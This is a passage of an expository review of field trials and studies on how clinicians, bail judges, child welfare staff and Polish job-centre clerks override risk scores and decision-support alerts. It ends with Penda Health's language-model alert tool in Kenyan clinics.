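The block might still have been better for patients overall because it stopped many dangerous combinations, though Strom and Schinnar note that nobody had checked how many bleeds this prevented. But its message made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic and not for those who urgently needed warfarin, and two of the four delays involved warfarin. Designers of a stronger block have to anticipate more of the legitimate reasons to override it.

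### Whether the audience makes the difference

One explanation for the success of the antibiotic prompt is that doctors do not want colleagues to read a weak excuse. If this is right, requiring doctors to type a reason would have little effect if nobody read it.

Another trial by the Philadelphia team seems to support this. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, randomised 1,963 clinicians to see either an ordinary warning about combining warfarin with certain painkillers or one they had to answer. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of the ordinary ones. The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.16), so requiring an answer had no detectable benefit.

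However, this trial and the antibiotic trial had different control groups as well as different audiences. Here the control group also saw a warning, so the trial measured only what the forced answer added. Meeker and colleagues' control group saw no prompt, so some of the benefit they measured may have come from the reminder of the guideline, which would have worked without a box to fill in.

Results from the antibiotic trial's other groups further complicate the audience explanation. The list of suggested alternatives interrupted doctors without asking them for a reason. Its estimated effect of −5.0 points was not statistically significant, but its interval overlaps heavily with the justification prompt's, so the trial does not establish that asking for a reason works better than suggesting alternatives. The comparison emails worked, and their effect lasted longer, even though they required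 no typing and went only to the clinician concerned. Doctors may therefore care how they compare with their peers even when no colleague sees the comparison.

Persell and colleagues' protocol for the antibiotic trial openly combines several mechanisms in one prompt. The prompt states a professional norm, makes the decision visible to colleagues and makes prescribing more work than not prescribing. It may also make doctors worry more about regretting an active choice. The researchers removed all of these at once when they switched the prompt off, so the later rise in prescribing does not show which one mattered. Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, classify the prompt as a change in effort rather than as social pressure, and call for more research on how such measures work.

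Their review also covers a trial with 96 primary care doctors in Pennsylvania, of whom 64 received lists of patients eligible for statins, which lower cholesterol. These 64 had to decide whether to prescribe for each patient and justify the decision. Half of them also saw how their prescribing compared with their peers'. Compared with usual care, prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points (interval −0.8 to 13.1) without the peer comparison and by 5.8 points (0.9 to 13.5) with it. These results are too close to show that the peer comparison increased prescribing further.

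The audience explanation is plausible, but none of these trials isolates it. A trial could do so by giving two groups of doctors the same message and text box, and telling only one group that colleagues would see what they typed. A third group would get the message without the box. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the audience, and comparing the group that typed privately with the third group would show the effect of having to write.

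A trial under way in the eastern United States adds machine learning to this kind of arrangement, but it will not settle the question either. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*. A model calculates each patient's risk of an opioid overdose every week. The researchers randomised 181 primary care practices to usual care, a flag on the records of high-risk patients, or the flag plus prompts. One prompt suggests prescribing naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Others ask for a reason when a doctor starts an opioid, orders a high dose or combines opioids with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

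Doctors can dismiss the request for a reason, but it returns at the next visit where it applies. If they type something, it stays away for three months, which gives a busy doctor an incentive to type anything at all. The main outcome is a score for safer prescribing, because overdoses are too rare for a trial of this size to detect a difference. The researchers planned the trial assuming that the flag and prompts together would raise the share of patients with naloxone from 12% to 20.7%. They expected much smaller gains on high doses (2.7 points) and on combinations with benzodiazepines (1.3 points), which are the decisions that require a reason. A good overall score could therefore come almost entirely from the naloxone prompt. The researchers expect results by mid-2027, and the separate results for doses and combinations will be better evidence about justification than the overall score.

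## Risk scores in bail, child welfare and job centres

Public officials in some fields use software that recommends decisions. The software typically calculates a risk score, a number that estimates how likely some outcome is, such as a defendant missing a court date. Most of these scores come from checklists or simple statistical formulas. Bail courts in Kentucky, a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania and job centres in Poland have all used them, with very different rules for overriding. A doctor can usually override a drug alert in a few seconds, while an official's override can require anything from a few words on the phone to a supervisor's approval or an entry in a log that a ministry can inspect.

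### Kentucky: a recommendation that judges can reject in a few words

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant must deposit money, known as bail, to leave jail before trial. Judges are supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public.

Kentucky has scored defendants in some form since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the checklist the state used from March 2011 to June 2013. A court employee interviewed the defendant, answered yes-or-no questions, mostly about the defendant's criminal record, and added up the points. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The employee then phoned a judge, who heard about the defendant and the alleged offence and decided within a few minutes. Judges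 heard the risk level but not the number of points.

Employees could choose whether to report the risk level in these calls until a 2011 law, House Bill 463, required it. The law also recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

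The law's recommendation was a large change from what judges had been doing. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have applied to scores below 4, not below 14.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson measured what happened after the scores became mandatory. The share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, The Intercept (2020) reports, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also observed that judges often disregarded the tool's results.

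Habit may not be the only reason the effect of Kentucky's risk scores faded. Criminal Legal News reports that later changes in the law gave judges more room to ignore recommendations, and that nobody oversaw how judges used them. Kentucky's effect faded while the courts were still using the scores, whereas the antibiotic prompt lost its effect after the researchers switched it off.

Judges may also have overridden the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Criminal Legal News describes 2019 research that found this pattern when the advice was to release moderate-risk defendants. (The article credits the research to Stevenson, but it is probably Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*.) Judges apparently read "moderate" as close to low for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. The label covers everything from 6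 to 13 points, which leaves room for such differences, and a stated reason like "flight risk" doesn't reveal them.

### How a recommendation shifts the blame

Many Kentucky judges already knew the risk level before the law, so a recommendation that only conveyed information should not have changed their decisions. Albright suggests instead that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks.

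An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 15% chance of committing a new offence or missing court if released without bail, and counts the public criticism that would follow as a harm of 100 units. Release then has an expected harm of 15. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a harm of 20, so its expected harm is 10 and the judge sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, so the judge can point to the law if something goes wrong. If this lowers the harm from criticism to 60, release has an expected harm of 9, and the judge releases the defendant even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

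Albright tested the idea on about 131,000 cases, comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Releases without money bail rose by about 50% in the first group. Some of that rise could have come from judges who started using the risk level only after the law, but Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. Albright also estimates that the recommendation itself increased these releases by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

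The same reasoning may explain why judges still overrode the recommendation so often. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's mistake becomes public, but a defendant who stays in jail has no way to show that release would have been safe. A judge who overrides the recommendation and sets bail therefore runs little risk of visible error. Beyond that, the law required only a few words on the phone for an override.

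None of these figures measures response quality. A judge may override a score because this defendant seems riskier than it suggests, and later events can partly settle that disagreement about facts. A judge may also override because the legislature wants to release more people than the judge does, which is a disagreement about policy.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to use a risk score before trial. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that differences in leniency would not affect the comparison.

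Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of the 700 commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. If 105 would have committed misconduct had the judge released the 700 defendants with the lowest risk scores, the judge's overrides added 15 cases.

The judge detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, so nobody can observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so more lenient judges released similar people. Angelova and colleagues used the behaviour of those released to estimate how the detained people would have behaved.

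On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

A court could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Similarly, the prescribers who overrode kidney alerts most often were about as likely to be right as the others. The two groups of judges also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

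The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. In the court data, the weaker judges put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although that arrest gave almost no information about the next case.

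Angelova and colleagues describe the evidence on these mechanisms as suggestive. The main result also depends on extrapolating from lenient judges to defendants whom stricter judges detained, although several other estimation methods gave similar results. If the result is right, one rule for all judges is a poor solution, because binding them all to the score would have reduced misconduct overall but also prevented overrides by the judges who were good at them.

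### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomised whether the court saw a defendant's risk score. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risks that the defendant will miss court, commit a new offence or commit a new violent offence. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge "may accept or modify or ignore", according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court received the assessment in half of cases.

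The same group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. The table combines early data from Dane County, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), with the Utah data from *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). It includes cases in which the judge never saw the recommendation, because the researchers could still calculate what it would have been.

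| Share of all cases | Dane, not shown | Dane, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Showing the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places. Override rates can mislead, because judges' decisions often differ from a recommendation they haven't seen. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when it was visible and 30.1% when it was hidden. Most of the apparent overrides were therefore decisions the judge would have made anyway. In Utah, judges who saw a recommendation to release still required bail about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% when they did not see it.

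Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the Dane County decisions became more accurate. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone without bail who then commits misconduct, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second kind can't be observed in any single case. But chance decided which cases came with a score, so the groups with and without scores should contain the same share of people who would behave well. If one group has 30 fewer well-behaved people released without bail, about 30 more well-behaved people in that group must have faced cash bail.

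The recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, and the judge did not clearly override the right ones. But following the recommendations automatically would have been worse, mainly because they called for cash bail too often. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had the language model Llama 3 decide the same cases from the same inputs, and it too was too strict. The best rule they found was to follow the Public Safety Assessment only when all three ratings were high, and even that improved accuracy very little.

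This contrasts with Angelova and colleagues' finding that the algorithm beat most judges, but the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their algorithm could not do worse than the judges by being too strict, as the Dane County recommendations did. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) also points out that the first Dane County analysis covered a single judge, who could easily have been better than most.

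*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) gives the trial's final results. It reports that the assessment moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest rating for new offences, for example, 45% were released without cash bail when the court had the assessment and 58% when it did not. Yet 28% of all defendants whose cases came with the assessment were involved in new criminal activity, against 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

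Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The assessment was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people rated as high risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people rated as low risk. Bail itself also seems to have had little effect on defendants' behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay some. The bail decision made no difference to whether the other 95% misbehaved, so neither a better score nor a better override could have improved that outcome. Either could still have spared people from paying or staying in jail.

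Imai and colleagues build on this point. A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but a good decision also depends on what will happen if the judge does. They divide defendants into four groups:

- Safe: the defendant will not be rearrested either way.
- Preventable: bail will prevent a rearrest.
- Backlash: bail will lead to a rearrest that would not otherwise have happened.
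- Hopeless: the defendant will be rearrested either way.

An ordinary risk score gives the same high rating to defendants whose rearrest could be prevented by bail ("preventable") and those who would be rearrested either way ("hopeless"). A judge who overrides a high score because bail would achieve nothing may therefore be right, even if the defendant is later rearrested. In that case, it would be a mistake to count the rearrest as a failed override.

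Dane County announced before the results of the randomized trial were in that, from January 2020, the court would receive the assessment in every eligible case (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Child welfare: asking a supervisor for an exception

Bail judges can overrule a risk score on their own authority, but child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes have to escalate the decision. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and software shows them a risk score for each report. A very high score leads to an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

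The rule requires staff to get approval before leaving a family with a very high score alone, but it doesn't require approval to investigate a family with a low score. This reflects a judgement that missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary investigation. It also makes wrongly high scores harder to correct than wrongly low ones.

For a time, a software fault caused the county's tool to miscalculate some of the scores shown to staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They were not simply ignoring the tool, because their decisions had changed after the county introduced it.

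Staff could do this because they did not depend on the score for their information. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the miscalculated inputs concerned families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and staff could look up the correct history themselves. Suppose the software omits three earlier reports about a family and shows a low score. A worker who opens the file will see the reports and can send an investigator without knowing that the software is faulty.

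This is unusually good evidence of appropriate reliance, because the faulty scores reached experienced staff during real work. In the classroom and photograph experiments, researchers planted the errors or measured them in artificial tasks. But the evidence measures whether staff followed the score, not what happened to the children. Faulty inputs are also easier to catch than a formula that weighs correct inputs badly, because a worker can check the inputs against the file.

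The finding shows that needing approval did not stop staff from resisting wrong scores, but not that approval improved their decisions. A supervisor might catch bad exceptions, or approve whatever a trusted colleague asks for. In the forecasting experiment by Khosrowabadi and colleagues, supervisors were too optimistic about planners' changes. Approval may also spread the blame if an exception goes wrong, which by Albright's reasoning could make staff more willing to ask for one. A county could test these effects by requiring approval for a random half of exceptions and comparing the results.

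### Poland: a typed reason and a warning

Poland's job centres used a score that officials almost never overrode. In 2014, the government began sorting unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, to decide what help they could apply for. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, 2% were in the first profile, for people who could find work fairly easily; 65% were in the second, for those who needed more help; and 33% were in the third, for those furthest from a job.

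Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that people given the third profile could not get any of the regular forms of support. They could join only certain special programmes, which job centres rarely ran. They had no right to appeal against their profile, and some did not know they had been profiled.

A computer assigned the profile from the answers to 24 questions. It took eight of the answers, such as age, education and time out of work, from existing records. A job-centre clerk asked the other questions in an interview and chose the closest answers from a list. The clerk could then change the profile, but had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that it logged every change, and the ministry could check the log.

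Clerks changed 0.58% of profiles, and only 49.3% of clerks had ever changed one. There were on average 234 unemployed people for each clerk in 2014, so that rate amounts to between one and two changes per caseload. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the system's end, says clerks made few changes because they mostly lacked the time to consider each case in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska likewise say that writing the justification took time and exposed the clerk to inspection by the ministry.

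Clerks had little time for each interview. At one understaffed office, they told researchers that they profiled 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which fills a working day. In national records for December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds per question. Taking even half a minute to type a reason would make such a short interview considerably longer.

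The ministry's instructions also did not encourage overrides that would help people. Training material allowed clerks to change a profile if they thought a person's attitude did not match their answers, and it portrayed the unemployed as likely to give false answers to get help they were not entitled to. Clerks had less official support if they wanted to move someone out of the third profile because the questions had missed something important.

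### Overrides that do not appear in the records

The 0.58% figure greatly understates how much clerks influenced the results, because they could shape the answers before the computer calculated a profile. They decided how to explain each question and sometimes skipped one when they thought they knew the answer. The unemployed person could not see the list of answers or check which one the clerk had ticked.

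One question was about what made it difficult for the person to take up work. Its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record, which people often mentioned. One clerk said she would tick "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address, because employers do not want to hire people without one, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" for someone whose problem was personal hygiene. Clerks also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. These practices were formal overrides only if the clerk changed the final profile.

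Clerks therefore had information that the computer lacked, and they could record it in the system. But doing so took time and invited an inspection, and ticking a convenient answer avoided both. AlgorithmWatch adds that practice varied between offices. In many, the computer effectively made the decision, while in others the score was one part of a wider assessment, and sometimes clerks adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person.

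In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. A ministry that looked only at the records could have missed this and concluded that clerks agreed with the computer more than 99% of the time.

Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, went to court for details of the system and published the questions and scoring rules. The Supreme Audit Office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. It noted that the rules scored women differently from men, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. The Human Rights Commissioner then challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what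 data the system could use.

After the ruling, the Polish government proposed to abolish profiling by December 2019. GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights, dates the system from 2014 to 2019. The court ruled on how the government had made the rules, not on how rarely clerks overrode the results. Clerks already had the power to override the system, so a law requiring that power, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk AI, would not by itself have fixed the Polish arrangement.

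### What a good override depends on

Officials overrode most often where doing so was least burdensome for them. Kentucky judges often disregarded the recommendation, while Polish clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. The burden of overriding only partly explains this difference, because judges also have more independence than clerks and the Kentucky recommendation was far more lenient than the judges it was meant to guide. Evidence from other courts and from the child welfare hotline suggests that the quality of overrides depends more on what officials know and how they use it than on how burdensome overriding is.

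The family's file gave hotline staff an independent source of facts. The better bail judges considered things the algorithm did not measure, such as mental illness. The extra information did not help the weaker judges, who could hear about the same matters in court but often reacted to the wrong ones. An organisation that wants better overrides therefore has to find out which extra facts predict outcomes. Courts could record what a judge relied on and compare it with later missed court dates and arrests, as forecasters can compare reason codes with sales. The courts would need a correction like that of Angelova and colleagues for detained defendants, because nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released.

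More time would probably have helped in Poland, where clerks had 15 seconds per question, barely enough to ask it and too little to investigate a doubtful answer. It is less clear that time explains the difference between good and bad overrides in general. Bail decisions also typically take minutes, but Angelova and colleagues found large differences in skill among judges in the same court.

The effect of penalties depends on which mistakes they punish. Kentucky judges could face public criticism for releasing a dangerous defendant but usually not for jailing a harmless one, and the recommendation reduced that imbalance. In Poland, clerks could be singled out from the log for changing a profile, but not for accepting a wrong one. A fairer review would also sample cases where the official followed the score, so that accepting a bad recommendation carries some risk too.

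The Polish ministry could have used the typed justifications to improve the questionnaire. If clerks had felt safe writing "homeless, and no answer covers this", a few dozen such entries would have shown that an option was missing. Instead, clerks ticked "too much competition", which put a false answer in the person's record and hid the fault from the people who could have corrected it.

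## Clinics in Kenya: alerts that must be acknowledged

The drug alerts in American practices followed fixed rules, which cover only mistakes that someone anticipated. Penda Health, a company with 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to look for mistakes of any kind. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the notes that a clinician types during a visit and interrupts if it finds a serious problem. The clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and complete a one-year internship before seeing patients on their own. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

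In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they did so in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, with use rising from 4% to 47%. The study warns that overconfidence limits the value of this design. A clinician who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for advice. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks every visit automatically.

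### How an alert reaches the clinician

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the new version works:

1. The clinician fills in one of five parts of the patient's record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines.
2. When the clinician moves on to another field, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o.
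3. The model returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action. Its prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and examples of what deserves each colour.
4. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can ignore. Red means a danger to the patient and opens a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician then changes the record or leaves it as it is. A change triggers another check.

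In one visit, a two-year-old had been vomiting and a blood test showed anaemia, but the clinician entered only tonsillitis as the diagnosis. A red alert flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it. Yellow alerts can also matter. Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

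Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert, but they can override its advice without giving a reason. This makes it more like the painkiller warning that Strom and colleagues tested in Philadelphia, where forcing clinicians to respond had no detectable benefit.

### Choosing when to interrupt

Penda chose to run the check when the clinician leaves a field. It had first considered running it when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was uncomfortable. Running the check while the clinician was typing would have been too early, because the model would have flagged unfinished notes.

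In testing, even this trigger could cause a loop of red alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing, acknowledging it counted as leaving the current field. That triggered a new check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. The engineers fixed this by no longer letting acknowledgements start a check.

The thresholds between colours mattered just as much, and Penda set them mainly by rewriting the prompt and its examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, stayed red because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were often reasonable, but resolving them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with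 Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool at first flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

Clinicians could rate each response with a thumbs up or down. The share of negative ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later, which suggests that these changes helped. However, clinicians rated only one response in eight.

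### Fewer errors in the records

Penda tested the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025 by giving it to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 outside doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the AI group's error rates were during an introductory month and during the main seven weeks.

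| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% interval) | Reduction in main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the raters found such errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and still found them in about 49% with it. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between two doctors rating the same treatment was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes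 compared with 13.0 without it.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' later behaviour is also a doubtful guide to quality. Those given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

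OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. It also advised Penda on developing the tool, and most of the other researchers worked for Penda. These interests could bias the results, although hiding the groups from the raters limits that bias.

### Red alerts left unresolved

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate to see whether clinicians acted on the alerts. The rate is the share of visits in which the model's final check of at least one category was still red. Penda could calculate it for the other group too, because the software ran the same checks on their visits without showing the results.

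At the start, the rate of unresolved problems was 35–40% in both groups, although clinicians in the AI group were supposed to see and acknowledge red alerts and those in the other group never saw one. The rate in the AI group later fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

In between, Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at work and found that the model's answers arrived too late because the system was handling so many requests at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Experienced colleagues gave weekly advice, and managers praised clinicians who used the tool well. Penda also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and showed which tenth of their peers they fell into. Their position surprised many of them. The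 emails in Meeker and colleagues' antibiotic trial used a similar comparison, and their effect lasted longer than that of the justification prompt.

Because Penda made these changes at about the same time, the study cannot separate their effects. It is also an imperfect test of compulsory acknowledgement, because in the early weeks red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements. Those weeks do show that a rule requiring acknowledgement can change very little in practice. In one early visit, the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen for an infant, who later died. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

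The left-in-red rate is a useful measure but an imperfect target. Raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. But the colour had no clear relation to the error rate for the choice of tests. A clinician can also clear some red alerts by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care.

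Some red alerts are wrong. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting too much to keep medicine down. Leaving that visit in red is the right decision. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates of visits left in red had reached 0%, so they either never received a wrong red alert or changed the record to clear it. Among the clinicians with the highest rates, the rates fell at first and then rose again.

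Clinicians in the AI group also made fewer initial mistakes, as measured by the model's alerts. The share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning from the alerts. They may have been learning better medicine, how to write notes that the model doesn't flag, or both.

### A trial with patient outcomes

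Four days after the first study ended, a trial began that was designed mainly to test whether patients benefited from AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

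Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). AI Consult therefore looks slightly worse than ordinary care in the raw rates but better after adjustment.

This is probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics with many AI patients, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw failure rate for the AI group will be higher even if the tool helps. The table uses invented numbers for two clinics to show how this can happen.

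| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) |

Patients do better with AI within each clinic but worse with AI overall, because most of the AI patients attend the clinic where failures are common. The adjusted analysis avoids this problem by comparing patients within clinics. Agweyu and colleagues do not report failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is an inference. Their estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is consistent with the explanation. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent confirmations.

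The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is also compatible with no benefit. The effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from any advice tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

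A panel of six Kenyan family doctors reviewed records from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher in the AI group for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan. Specific decisions improved less. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, including no antibiotic where none was needed. The trial also found no clear improvement in the use of malaria drugs or the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost.

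### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the model's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The panel then judged whether the clinician's response to each alert was justified.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified | Share justified |
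|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 | 92% |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 | 15% |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 | 8% |
| All responses | 1,000 | 284 | 716 | 28% |

The experts therefore considered more than seven in ten responses unjustified. In fewer than a third of these, the clinician rejected the advice outright. In most, the clinician followed only part of it, for example by correcting a prescription but not ordering the recommended test. A hospital that recorded each alert only as "accepted" or "overridden" could easily have counted these partial responses as successes.

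The experts also seem to have accepted few reasons for departing from good advice. Clinicians ignored 17 pieces of advice that the panel had rated unsafe or inappropriate, and the panel considered 18 refusals justified. These could be mostly the same cases, since the two counts are close, but the published figure does not show whether they are. Clinicians may have had reasons that were not in the records. For example, a drug may have been out of stock, or the patient may have been unable to pay for a test. In the earlier study, clinicians had asked Penda to make the model's advice fit locally available drugs.

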